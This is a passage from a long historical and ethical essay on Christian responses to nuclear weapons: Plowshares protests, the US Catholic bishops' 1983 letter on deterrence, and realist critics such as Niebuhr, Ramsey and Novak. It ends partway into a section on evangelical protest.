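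Merton sympathised with the Catonsville Nine but never fully endorsed their action. He noted with approval that they had accepted the prospect of jail "in the classic nonviolent fashion". He died before Daniel Berrigan and several of the others went into hiding in 1970 instead of reporting to prison, a decision Day disliked. The Plowshares groups avoided repeating this by making arrest part of the action.

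Merton also worried about the effect on ordinary people. Forest (1978), in *Thomas Merton's Struggle with Peacemaking*, quotes his statement of December 1965, in which he preferred patient teaching to "acts of defiance which antagonize the average person without enlightening him". The reaction of Harold Jackson, one of the Milwaukee prosecutors, seemed to support this worry. Jackson called the draft laws obscene, but he told Gray that the people burning draft files were "the worst thing that could happen to us liberals". The Berrigans could say that they were not acting for results, but this does not fully answer Merton, even though he had himself told Forest not to depend on results. A witness is trying to tell people the truth, and she conveys little of it if they see only vandals. Daniel Berrigan later regretted that he and Merton never had a chance to talk about Catonsville.

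Secrecy troubled Forest more as he grew older. In *Some reservations about Plowshare actions*, Forest (1993) told the Los Angeles Catholic Worker that anyone planning to damage property has to hide the plan, because "if you tell them you're coming, they won't let you in". Ammon Hennacy, by contrast, had mailed his leaflet to the police and the FBI before the first air-raid protest. Plowshares activists are completely open once they have acted, and they can fairly say that they hide nothing for their own benefit. But secrecy beforehand limits whom they can ask for advice. Young could consult Quakers outside his campaign. A Plowshares group that did the same would risk a call to the police, so its members have to rely mostly on one another and a few trusted outsiders.

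## The US Catholic bishops' letter on war and peace, 1980–1983

In November 1980, two months after the action at King of Prussia, the American Catholic bishops began a study of nuclear weapons, working far more openly than a Plowshares group could. They questioned former defence secretaries, serving officials and antinuclear protesters, and published their drafts so that anyone could object. Their final letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, condemned most possible uses of nuclear weapons but accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being, on conditions.

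### A pacifist and a former navy chaplain

The idea of temporarily accepting deterrence had appeared by 1979, when Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia testified for the bishops in favour of SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet missiles and bombers. He said that Catholics were dissatisfied with deterrence and wanted negotiators eventually to phase it out. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* quotes him as saying that if the hope of disarmament disappeared, the church "would almost certainly have to shift" to condemning both the use and the possession of nuclear weapons.

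John Roach, the president of the bishops' conference, asked five bishops to draft a letter, led by Joseph Bernardin, who was known for working out compromises. John O'Connor had served as a navy chaplain for 27 years and risen to rear admiral. Thomas Gumbleton was the pacifist who had helped launch Pax Christi USA. "We were at opposite ends of the spectrum," Gumbleton recalled in the Catholic Review. The other two, Daniel Reilly and George Fulcher, had not taken sides.

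Fahey (2022), in *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution*, describes how Pax Christi members had already invited bishops to their meetings and held three Bishops' Day of Peace gatherings in 1977 and 1978, hoping to educate the bishops and win their support.

### Three drafts

In its first draft, in June 1982, the committee allowed the United States to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons if it aimed only at military targets. It dropped that passage from the second draft, in November 1982, because the bishops had decided that any nuclear exchange would grow into all-out war. According to Time, when reporters pressed Bernardin, he admitted that the new text was ambiguous on whether using nuclear weapons could ever be moral.

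According to a January 1983 newspaper report, *Catholic bishops end their N-summit*, the second draft also condemned any intent or threat to use nuclear weapons, and tolerated possession only while the two superpowers moved towards disarmament. The committee strengthened Krol's warning by leaving out his "almost".

Nearly three hundred bishops debated this draft in Washington. Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap it because he thought it ignored the evils of Soviet communism. Krol asked for a clearer statement that nations may resist aggression. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, complained in an open letter that the committee had overlooked American proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The bishops voted, with only four against, to finish the letter at another meeting in Chicago.

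On 18 and 19 January 1983, Bernardin and his colleagues discussed the draft at the Vatican with bishops from six Western European countries, some of whom worried about what it meant for their countries' defence. Bernardin said afterwards that any differences were over how to apply the church's principles, not over the principles themselves (The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter*). That month the Pope asked the committee to separate authoritative teaching from its practical application.

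The third draft came out in April. Education Week (1983) reported that Bernardin told a meeting of Catholic educators the committee had made it more "flexible", partly to accommodate the views of conservative clergy and the Reagan administration. For example, the draft called for a "curb" on new nuclear weapons instead of a "halt", but the bishops restored "halt" in Chicago. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms* credits the administration with two lasting changes: the bishops acknowledged its interest in arms control and recorded its statement that it did not target civilian populations. The bishops approved the letter on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. It had grown from 66 pages to 150, according to the magazine *America*.

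The most important change for the argument was that the final version, as the Jesuit moral theologian Richard McCormick observed, did not go into whether deterrence involves an intention to do wrong, as the earlier drafts had. The bishops had at first tolerated the possession of nuclear weapons but condemned the threat to use them, and they ended by accepting deterrence as a policy.

### Cities, first use and limited war

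The bishops began with attacks on cities, in paragraphs 147 to 149. The Second Vatican Council had already condemned such attacks, but the bishops stated explicitly that the ban holds even after an enemy has destroyed American cities. It also applies to the people who receive the order: "No Christian can rightfully carry out orders" that deliberately aim at killing non-combatants.

In paragraphs 150 to 156 the bishops said they could not think of any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale". This contradicted NATO's plan to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops argued from risk, because expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle would probably lose control of a nuclear exchange, which could lead to mass destruction. They accepted that NATO would need time to build another defence, and later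 reluctantly conceded that this might mean spending more on conventional forces.

The bishops were less definite about a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack (paragraphs 157 to 161). They asked six questions, including whether leaders would know what was happening and whether casualties would still run into the millions. Unless someone could answer these questions satisfactorily, the bishops would remain "highly skeptical" that a nuclear war could stay limited. They placed the burden of proof on those who thought it could.

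But the bishops never said that every possible use of a nuclear weapon would be wrong. Their acceptance of deterrence depends on this small gap in the prohibition. If every use were wrong, the crew of a missile submarine could not rightly stand ready to fire its missiles.

### Three conditions for deterrence

The bishops relied on John Paul II's June 1982 message to the United Nations for their judgement on deterrence. He had allowed a balanced deterrent as a step towards disarmament, but warned against being satisfied with this minimum, which was always exposed to "the real danger of explosion". The bishops read him as trying to protect both the world from nuclear war and smaller nations from domination.

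In paragraph 186 they applied his message to American policy and arrived at "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence". Paragraph 188 gives the three conditions:

1. Deterrence may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Planning to fight a long nuclear war, or to "prevail" in one, is unacceptable.
2. A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack, but it must not seek superiority.
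3. Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, so people should judge each new weapon or strategy by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

These conditions ruled out some of what the Reagan administration wanted. In paragraph 190 the bishops opposed missiles that seemed useful mainly for a first strike, and a note reported that several experts put the new MX and Pershing II missiles in that category. The bishops also recommended a verifiable agreement with the Soviet Union to halt new weapons, followed by deep cuts and a complete ban on nuclear tests.

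The third condition is weak because the bishops set no deadline and did not say what would follow if disarmament never came. Krol had warned in 1979 that the church might then have to condemn possession of nuclear weapons, but the bishops left this out when they quoted other parts of his testimony in paragraph 170. They returned to the conditions in a reassessment ten years after the letter.

### What a Catholic had to accept

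The bishops stressed that their statements did not all carry the same authority. Universal moral principles, such as the immunity of non-combatants, bind every Catholic. The bishops' applications of those principles are prudential judgements, which depend on facts that may change or that reasonable people may read differently. Catholics must consider these seriously but may disagree. Applied to the main conclusions, the distinction comes out roughly like this:

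| Conclusion | Paragraphs | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Never deliberately attack civilians | 147–149 | binding principle |
| Never start a nuclear war | 150–156 | prudential judgement |
| Doubt that nuclear war can stay limited | 157–161 | prudential judgement |
| Accept deterrence on three conditions | 186–188 | prudential judgement, guided by the Pope's message |
| Halt new weapons and cut arsenals | 190–191 | prudential judgement |

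A Catholic general who thought NATO needed the option of using nuclear weapons first could therefore disagree with his bishops in good conscience, but he could not agree to destroy Moscow.

A Catholic who considered deterrence a sin had the same freedom. In paragraph 283, however, the bishops remarked that some on that side of the debate insisted on conclusions that might be legitimate but "cannot be made obligatory" on the basis of church teaching. A Plowshares activist could call the bomb a sin, but she could not say that the church required other Catholics to agree with her about deterrence.

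### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

If destroying a city is always wrong, it is hard to see how a government can rightly threaten to do so. McCormick illustrates this traditional difficulty with a man who plans to play tennis but has decided to commit adultery if it rains. Morally, he is already an adulterer, even if it doesn't rain. Richard McSorley had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1976, and the Catholic philosophers Finnis, Boyle and Grisez developed it at length in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987).

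Finnis and his co-authors started from the rule that nobody may intentionally kill innocent people. They argued that it is also wrong to intend such a killing conditionally, and that Western deterrence contains this intention. According to a review in New Blackfriars, they meant two kinds of threat. In "city-swapping", each side would destroy some of the other's cities during a war to force the other to stop. In a final retaliation, a country that had already lost everything would destroy its enemy's cities.

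*Just Say No*, a hostile review in Crisis Magazine, fairly explains that on this argument deterrence is immoral even if nobody ever fires a missile, so the countries that practise it have a duty to disarm whatever the other side does. The New York Review of Books quotes the philosophers' view that morality "requires the West to oppose the Soviets" as well as forbidding the intent to kill innocents. But they did not think that a duty to resist tyranny could justify an intention to murder. In an earlier lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Germain Grisez had concluded that everyone who shares the intention should repent and immediately help to dismantle the deterrent.

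James Turner Johnson, reviewing the book in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, found the argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. He held that civilian immunity had developed out of prudential considerations, and that the philosophers had confused it with the absolute command not to kill the innocent. If he was right, a government might sometimes weigh immunity against other goods. The bishops could not use this reply, because they had listed immunity among the universally binding principles.

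Another objection is that a nuclear threat differs from the tennis player's plan because a government makes its threat to prevent the situation in which it would carry it out, while the player does nothing to affect the weather. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan rejects the argument from intention but still opposes deterrence for other reasons.

Whether a nuclear threat can be right depends largely on why a conditional intention is wrong. If it is wrong only because it makes a terrible act more likely, then a threat that makes nuclear war less likely might be right. But suppose a father sincerely resolves to kill his neighbour's children if the neighbour ever hurts his own. Even if his threat keeps everyone safe, he has become willing to murder children.

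The bishops wrote that Catholics must refuse to intend evil "even to save our own lives", and in paragraph 178 they ruled out any intention to kill the innocent as part of deterrence. They therefore could not accept deterrence just because it worked, but also needed grounds for thinking that American policy did not involve this intention.

### Bluff, possession and military targets

The threat might be a bluff, with a president letting Moscow believe that he would destroy its cities after privately deciding never to do so. Finnis and his co-authors denied that deterrence could work this way, and they were surely right about a large arsenal. Although a president can keep such a secret, thousands of officers cannot, so the crews have to be genuinely ready to fire. Citizens who support the policy also believe the threat is real and support it on that understanding.

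Defenders of deterrence can also argue that a government has the weapons but has not decided what it would do with them, and that Soviet leaders would have reason to be afraid as long as the missiles existed. This is the best reply in theory, because someone who has not decided whether to kill does not yet intend to. But American missiles had assigned targets and crews trained to launch them on command, and administration officials told the bishops that they were prepared to retaliate "in a massive way if necessary".

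The bishops relied mainly on Clark's claim, in a January 1983 letter to Bernardin, that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such", only the Soviet Union's ability to make war. They accepted that this met the requirement of civilian immunity, "in principle at least". If the government intended to destroy only military targets, the deaths of people nearby might be a foreseen side effect, as they are when an air force bombs a munitions factory.

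The bishops then pointed out that aiming only at military targets would spare few civilians. American planners had identified 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials agreed that a large exchange would kill almost as many people as if the missiles had been aimed at cities. The bishops judged such strikes disproportionate even if nobody intended the civilian deaths. Aiming at military targets might also press Soviet leaders to fire first in a crisis, if American missiles could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.

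John Ford's point that a commander who bombs to break morale needs the civilians to be there also applies to deterrence. If Soviet leaders held back because they feared losing the people of Moscow, then the danger to those people helped make the threat work, even if they were not listed as targets. A defender of the threat could answer that Soviet leaders cared more about their army and their own survival. In that case, a threat against isolated military targets might have been enough, but the United States had planned for a great deal more.

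The bishops' position is therefore consistent only if the country is prepared to use a few nuclear weapons, away from cities, and if that readiness is enough to deter an attack. But they doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war so small. They also had to take the government's word for its intentions.

### What the letter gave a lawbreaker

While the bishops debated, other Catholics were going to court for protesting against nuclear weapons. *Time* reported that nine protesters had just been sentenced for trying to damage a nuclear submarine at Groton, Connecticut. Two nuns had used forged passes to enter the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, where they put up signs reading "Dachau" and "Death Factory". Daniel Berrigan, who faced five to ten years in prison for his part in the King of Prussia protest, was delighted by the change in the church. "Now there are bishops at our side and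 Jesuits putting up bail," he said.

The committee had consulted protesters, but the words "civil disobedience" do not appear in the letter. How far the letter could justify breaking the law depends on which law is broken.

The bishops gave their strongest support to soldiers who refused orders to kill civilians. They repeated the Second Vatican Council's praise for people who openly resist criminal commands, and told members of the armed forces that such a refusal was an act "of courage and patriotism". They did not tell missile officers to resign, but an officer who followed their teaching would have to be ready to disobey an order to destroy a city. If enough officers were ready to disobey, any threat against cities would become a bluff.

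The letter also supported people who refused to fight. The bishops wrote that "no state may demand blind obedience", and asked for legal protection for both pacifists and those who objected to a particular war. They presented nonviolence and just war theory as two ways of judging war that "support and complement one another", which gave Catholic pacifists a more secure place than the Council had. But they offered nonviolence as a choice for individuals, and held that governments still had a duty to defend their people, by force if necessary.

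The bishops gave workers in the arms industry much less guidance than Leroy Matthiesen had given those at Pantex. In paragraph 318 they said they did not pretend to have clear answers. They wanted the Catholic community to support people who left such work for reasons of conscience, and to help those who stayed continue to examine what they did.

The letter offered encouragement but no permission to someone who planned to cut a fence. The bishops praised the nonviolent witness of Dorothy Day and Martin Luther King without mentioning that both had gone to jail. They admired the Danes who would not hand over Jews to the Nazis and the Norwegians who refused to teach Nazi propaganda in schools. They also suggested training citizens to refuse cooperation with an invader or an undemocratic government. But these were examples of disobeying tyrants. In their own democracy, the bishops defended the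 right to dissent and urged Catholics to influence public opinion.

Some of the letter's theology would have been familiar to Plowshares activists. The bishops wrote that Christians should "never expect complete success within history" and should regard persecution as normal. They wanted the country to express "profound sorrow" for the atomic bombings of 1945, which Day had demanded for years. She had offered her time in jail as a penance for Hiroshima. The bishops committed themselves to fasting and eating no meat on Fridays, and invited other Catholics to join them.

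### The objection from Pax Christi

Gumbleton was proud that so few bishops had voted against the letter. But he and others in Pax Christi thought it should not have accepted deterrence at all. In paragraphs 197 and 198 the bishops acknowledged, without naming anyone, "many strong voices" in their own ranks who challenged the strategy. These critics argued that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and that politicians could use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons. They wanted the church to issue a prophetic challenge instead.

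The majority replied, in paragraph 192, that condemning deterrence outright would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". This is a fair answer to people who think deterrence is too likely to fail, but it doesn't answer those who object to the intention behind deterrence, because their objection doesn't depend on a forecast.

Gordon Zahn, who had helped to found Pax Christi USA, made a broader complaint in a 1986 London lecture, *Peace, War and the Christian Conscience*. He said that for 1,500 years the church had been too ready to support wars and reluctant to challenge its members to practise active nonviolence. The bishops had done more than their predecessors to answer this complaint, but they still presented nonviolence only as an option.

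Gumbleton's side probably could not have won much more in 1983. An outright condemnation would have contradicted the Pope's 1982 message, and O'Connor and many other bishops would have opposed it. Conservative Catholics such as Michael Novak and George Weigel thought the bishops had already conceded too much to the peace movement.

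## Realist and neoconservative objections and the replies, 1940–1991

Michael Novak, one of the Catholics who thought the bishops had conceded too much, drew openly on the Protestant Reinhold Niebuhr. Niebuhr, who taught at Union Theological Seminary in New York, published "Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist" in 1940, when Germany had conquered most of western Europe and the United States was still neutral. The essay became the best-known statement of Christian realism, which holds that sin makes coercive power necessary for justice and order.

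### Niebuhr's case against pacifism

Niebuhr had once been a pacifist and national chairman of the Fellowship of Reconciliation. McKeogh, in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Christian Realism/Christian Idealism*, traces his change of mind to the Depression, not to Hitler. Niebuhr had come to believe that American workers would get justice only if they had enough power to demand it, and he later applied the same reasoning to nations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

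1. Everyone sins. Even "the most saintly life", in a passage that the theologian Schubert Ogden quotes, breaks the command to love one's neighbour.
2. Groups are more selfish than individuals, and no nation will sacrifice itself for another.
3. People therefore cannot live together by consent alone. Governments must coerce, and justice depends on balancing one power against another.
4. A nation that refuses to fight leaves its own people, and others, to whoever is willing to use force.

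Niebuhr admired pacifists who lived by the ethic of Jesus without presenting it as a strategy, and wrote that people who fight "need this testimony of the absolutist against us". He mainly criticized liberal Protestants who thought pacifism would work as a national policy. Crisis Magazine's *Why the Church Is Not Pacifist* (1984), a Catholic restatement of Niebuhr's essay, likewise accepts pacifism as the witness of a few but calls it heresy once they offer it as "a statecraft for this world".

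Dorothy Day could not have accepted this compliment, because she held that individuals and governments had to follow the same morality. The compliment also lets a realist honour pacifists without ever reconsidering a policy because of them.

Niebuhr also accused pacifists of self-righteousness. He thought nobody could keep a clear conscience in politics, since using power and refusing to use it can both do harm. Kristen Tobey's account of Plowshares activists who publicly separate themselves from a warlike state and a complacent church gives this charge some support. The charge fits Day less well, since she wrote "we" when describing the guilt for Hiroshima. Niebuhr's brother Richard, also a theologian, had already given another answer in 1932, when he argued against American intervention in Manchuria. Van Dyke, in *‘Serenity’ in an Uncertain Age*, quotes his view that radical Christians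 hold back because they "cannot fool themselves into a sense of superior righteousness". That is a good reply, but it justifies holding back rather than trespassing at a nuclear site.

John Howard Yoder, who based his own case on the cross and the resurrection, argued in a separate essay on Niebuhr that Niebuhr turned what sinful people usually do into what they ought to do. He also complained that Niebuhr had left out the church, a group that Christians believe God can make better than its members. The conduct of churches in wartime may be a reason to prefer Niebuhr's estimate.

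Martin Luther King, who recalled in *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958) that he nearly accepted everything Niebuhr wrote, decided that Niebuhr had confused pacifism with giving in, since a nonviolent resister opposes evil as actively as a soldier does. Niebuhr had recommended Gandhi's methods to Black Americans in 1932, but he regarded a boycott as coercion and did not think that using one made anyone innocent. Crisis Magazine adds that if Christians defend nonviolence because it works, they should be ready to give it up where it doesn't. King's campaigns are therefore weak evidence for a pacifist who would refuse to fight in every case.

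### His unease about the bomb

Niebuhr disliked the bombing of German cities but thought the Allies could not renounce it without surrendering to an enemy who had not renounced it. He gave qualified support to the use of the atomic bomb, calling it the culmination of the United States' own strategy of total war. Yet Van Dyke quotes him as admitting that Americans had "reached the level of Nazi morality" in defending the bomb's use by arguing that it shortened the war.

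In *Editorial Note* (1946), Niebuhr reported that a committee of theologians he belonged to wanted American Christians to show repentance for using the bomb without warning, perhaps by paying for relief work in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Day also wanted penance, but she thought a repentant country would give up the bomb, and Niebuhr doubted that it could.

In *The Atomic Issue*, Niebuhr (1945) gave four reasons why outlawing the weapon would probably fail. Earlier bans on weapons had mostly failed, and the one on poison gas had held only because gas was of little use. Inspectors would have to search every physics laboratory and mine, and a reported violation might start a war. Countries without the bomb would never think the arrangement fair, because the others would still know how to build it. And a ban would keep the bomb out of only the start of a major war, since either side could build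 one before the war ended. He preferred to share the secret with the Soviet Union, which would soon discover it anyway, but saw that no American government would dare. He later wrote that Americans would destroy themselves morally if they used the hydrogen bomb, just as an enemy who used it would destroy them physically.

Some of Niebuhr's readers eventually decided that realism required more than he had asked for. *The Nuclear Reality* (1982) is an essay by an army chaplain and Korean War veteran who had quoted Niebuhr to fellow Presbyterians in 1980, when he thought they were drifting into pacifism, and told them they were trying to live in history without sinning. Two years later he thought the issue was "whether we are to live in history at all". Though still not a pacifist, he now believed that two countries with 50,000 nuclear weapons between them had a shared interest in survival,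 and that planning for conflict as usual was no longer realistic.

### Paul Ramsey and the babies on the bumpers

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist who taught at Princeton, accepted much of Niebuhr's view of power but wanted firmer rules for using it. In *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961) and *The Just War* (1968), he derived both the right to fight and the immunity of civilians from love of neighbour. He argued that love may require a Christian to stop an attacker by force, but that it also forbids killing the attacker's children to influence him, because they are not attacking anyone.

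For this reason Ramsey condemned threats against cities. He asked readers to imagine a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has found a baby tied to his front bumper. Everyone drives very carefully and no baby is hurt, but it is still a monstrous way to regulate traffic.

Ramsey thought the West could keep its nuclear weapons, aim them only at military forces, and still deter an attack. The enemy would know that even a war against military targets would kill a great many of its civilians. It could also never be certain that its cities were safe, because a missile that can hit an air base can hit a town. Ramsey at first added that a government might let the enemy believe it would attack cities even if it did not mean to, but he later withdrew this suggestion.

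The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a planner who relies on civilian deaths to frighten the enemy can hardly call them incidental. The American bishops faced the same problem in 1983. Walzer thought nuclear weapons had "exploded the just war theory", a phrase quoted in VQR. He concluded that deterrence was wrong but that governments might have to practise it until they found another defence.

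### Novak's "Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age"

Novak, a lay Catholic at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, wrote his long essay in response to the bishops' early drafts. It appeared in *Catholicism in Crisis* in March 1983, and *National Review* gave it an entire issue in April, according to the Kirk Center. The argument of Novak (1983), in *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, comes to this:

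1. A handful of Soviet leaders, answerable to no electorate, held an ideology in which socialism had to replace capitalism. Nobody could safely rely on their promises.
2. Governments have a duty to protect the innocent. Jesus accepted his own humiliation and death, but nobody may accept them on behalf of other people.
3. A country can use nuclear weapons to intimidate as well as to destroy. If the West disarmed, the Soviet Union could dictate to it without firing a missile.
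4. No available policy is wholly good, so leaders should choose the one that leads to the least evil.
5. They should therefore keep the deterrent and be genuinely ready to use it.

Novak illustrated the value of deterrence by supposing that Japan had been able to destroy Sacramento and Portland in 1945. He doubted that President Truman would then have ordered the attack on Hiroshima.

Novak compared the intentions of a nation with nuclear weapons to those of a policeman who carries a gun. The policeman hopes never to fire and will do so only within the law, unlike a burglar or a murderer. Novak distinguished a "fundamental" intention that the weapons never be used from a "secondary" intention to be ready to use them, and thought deterrence needed both. He rejected bluffing as a public lie.

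The comparison with a policeman fails on the point that matters most to Novak's critics, because a policeman points his gun at the criminal, not at the criminal's family. Novak acknowledged that a strategy aimed at cities holds non-combatants hostage, yet in the part of the essay reprinted by Crisis Magazine he recommended targeting both cities and military sites. He answered that the proper test was which choice prevents the greater evil, not whether a good end has an evil means, and so gave up the rule that John Ford, Elizabeth Anscombe and the Second Vatican Council had all relied on.

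Several Catholic reviewers noticed the problem. Crisis Magazine's *We Won’t Because We Will* called the essay a treat to watch, like "a first-class lawyer arguing a manifestly bad case". In *“Americanist” Permissivism*, Loesch suggested that orthodox defenders of deterrence had more reason than she did to be exasperated with Novak, because he might be defending the right policy for the wrong reason.

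### Who may judge the facts?

Novak also thought the bishops were exceeding their competence. Following the French philosophers Jacques Maritain and Étienne Gilson, he divided Christian teaching into three areas. Bishops have full authority over the life of the spirit, and they can teach usefully about the social order, though with more risk of error. Judgements about worldly facts and tactics, such as whether the Soviet Union would keep a treaty, normally belong to lay people.

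The bishops partly conceded this in their final letter by separating binding principles from their own policy judgements. But when a Pentagon official complained to the chaplain in *The Nuclear Reality* that bishops were "tampering in geopolitical areas", the chaplain replied that the possible killing of human beings was surely a moral question. And if lay Catholics must judge the facts for themselves, Day had as much right to do so as Novak.

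### Weigel and the French bishops

George Weigel's *Tranquillitas Ordinis* (1987) takes its title from Augustine, who defined peace as "the tranquillity of order". Weigel argued that the peace governments can build is the order of a just political community, in which people settle disputes by law. He saw totalitarian rule as the chief threat to that order and the weapons as mainly a symptom of the conflict. He thought American Catholics since the Second Vatican Council had forgotten this and treated the weapons as the underlying problem, when they should have asked how to extend freedom and law, including in the Soviet bloc.

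This is a fair criticism of protesters who said little about Soviet prisoners. But weapons can also create dangers that no government wants. Novak admitted that missiles aimed at an enemy's missiles could tempt both sides to fire in haste. A pacifist would add that Augustine was not praising an order that depends on being ready to burn Moscow.

*Gagner la paix* ("Winning the Peace"), the French bishops' statement of November 1983, defended deterrence. The French bishops had a harder problem than the Americans, because France had a small arsenal and openly aimed it at cities. They accepted that the Council had condemned the destruction of cities, but argued that the immorality of using the weapons does not obviously make it immoral to threaten their use. They reasoned that a state without a deterrent might have to choose between war and giving in to blackmail. A private person may accept that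 risk, but a government has others to protect. They called this an ethic of distress and attached conditions: the weapons must be for defence only and no more numerous than necessary, with every precaution against accident, and the country must work actively for peace.

The American bishops accepted deterrence partly because their government said it did not target civilians as such. The French bishops accepted it even though their own government did target civilians. They were more candid about the targets than the Americans, but they still had to explain how a submarine crew could rightly stand ready to commit what the Second Vatican Council had called a crime.

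### Whether the West should have disarmed

Someone can think deterrence immoral without wanting to break the law, or can trespass at a base in support of a treaty that would leave both sides with some weapons. The critics often treated these positions as one. If John Finnis and his co-authors were right about intention, the Soviet threat makes deterrence more dangerous to give up but does not make it moral.

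The critics had a stronger case on disarmament. Novak pointed out that the United States had frozen its numbers of missiles and bombers in the late 1960s while the Soviet Union kept building. He quoted Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "When we build, they build. When we stop building, they build." Novak overstated American restraint, since the United States was meanwhile fitting several warheads to many of its missiles. But his point still counts against the hope that the Soviet Union would follow a good example.

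Novak also borrowed C. S. Lewis's argument that only free societies tolerate pacifists, who achieve nothing if they are few and, if they are many, deliver their country to a neighbouring state that tolerates none. *Speak Truth to Power* had offered two replies, that a small minority can change what everyone else is willing to discuss, and that a disarmed people could refuse to cooperate with an invader. The American bishops also discussed such resistance, which Crisis Magazine took as a plan for surrender, though the bishops had never proposed unilateral disarmament. Raymond Hunthausen answered more directly that Christians should disarm and accept the risk. A believer can accept that risk for herself, but it is much harder to see how she could accept it for neighbours who disagree with her, as Novak and the French bishops both insisted.

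### Is disobedience undemocratic?

Abe Fortas, a Supreme Court justice, set out the democratic objection in *Concerning Dissent and Civil Disobedience* (1968). He accepted that people might disobey a law that was itself immoral, as Black southerners had disobeyed segregation laws, but not that they might break a good law to protest about something else, as most nuclear protesters did. In a democracy they could speak, publish, sue and vote. Someone who loses the argument and then damages a missile is claiming more say than her neighbours, and a sincere conscience does not make her better informed about Soviet intentions. Her opponents can also break the law on grounds of conscience, as members of the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue did from 1988 when they blocked clinic doors, sure that they were obeying God.

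Protesters could reply that voters had never had much say over nuclear weapons. Truman did not consult the public before bombing Hiroshima, and in 1982 Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, said that "the potential victims have not been brought into the debate yet". Many of them were Russians or children, who could not vote in American elections. But this reply was weaker by 1984, after two years of intense public argument. Large majorities told pollsters that they favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but 49 states voted to re-elect Reagan, who opposed it.

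A Plowshares activist would answer that no majority can authorise murder. If deterrence is murderous, she is right that a vote does not make it moral, but it does not follow that she may enforce her own verdict. Her best defence is that she doesn't try to, since she leaves the policy in place and submits to a trial. This defence works much better for a symbolic act than for an attempt to put a submarine out of service.

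### Who was right about the Cold War?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in 1983 when new American missiles arrived in Europe, but in 1987 they accepted essentially the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981. Conservatives credited Western firmness for the change. In 1990 a Catholic magazine published a retrospective on the bishops' letter titled *Failed Prophecies*, though it granted that American policymakers had studied the letter seriously.

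Peace campaigners replied that European protesters had called for zero missiles first. They could also cite John Paul II's account of the fall of communism in *Centesimus Annus* (1991), which observed that many had expected only another war to overturn the division of Europe, but that "the non-violent commitment of people" had overcome it instead. Weigel also welcomed that revolution, and in *The Final Revolution* (1992) he gave much of the credit to the Pope's influence in Poland. But the crowds of 1989 succeeded partly because Gorbachev did not use tanks against them, whereas earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

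Historians disagree about how much protest affected Reagan. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that it pushed him into arms control, citing his remark to his secretary of state in October 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also finds that the freeze campaign helped bring the administration into arms talks in 1982. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated for President Carter, joked at the time that those talks were "conceived in sin", meaning public pressure. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the main change later, to around January 1984, and attributes it to Reagan's own growing fear of an accidental war. On the Soviet side, Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) finds that Western scientists and doctors influenced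 Gorbachev's decisions, including his halt to nuclear testing.

Protest probably brought the talks forward, although Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions mattered more to their success. Most of the evidence for protest's influence concerns marches, lobbying and private meetings. It does not show that trespassing at bases or hammering on missiles made a separate difference.

The pacifists' proposals were also never tested, because no Western nuclear power disarmed. Deterrence may have prevented a war, but luck also played a part. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The Cold War's peaceful end helps Novak most, since he judged deterrence by its consequences. It does not answer Ramsey's objection to threatening cities, because his analogy of babies tied to car bumpers already assumed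 that no baby would be hurt.

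## Protestants and evangelicals against the bomb, 1980–1988

Protestants such as Reinhold Niebuhr and Paul Ramsey had supplied many of the best arguments for nuclear deterrence. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration hoped for more help from evangelicals, Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) said officials were relying on them as "a counterweight to liberal church involvement in the nuclear freeze", according to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Jump with Both Feet into Debate on Nuclear Arms* (1982). But some evangelicals had already joined the protesters, and several older Protestant churches condemned deterrence more firmly than the Catholic bishops, who had accepted it on conditions.

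### Sojourners and the New Abolitionist Covenant

Jim Wallis grew up in suburban Detroit and started a magazine with fellow students at an evangelical seminary near Chicago in 1971. The magazine and the community he and his friends formed in a poor part of Washington both later took the name *Sojourners*. In Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let’s Do It Again*, movement veterans recall that Wallis passed the idea of a nuclear freeze to Randy Kehler, an organiser who helped put it on local ballots in Massachusetts in 1980.

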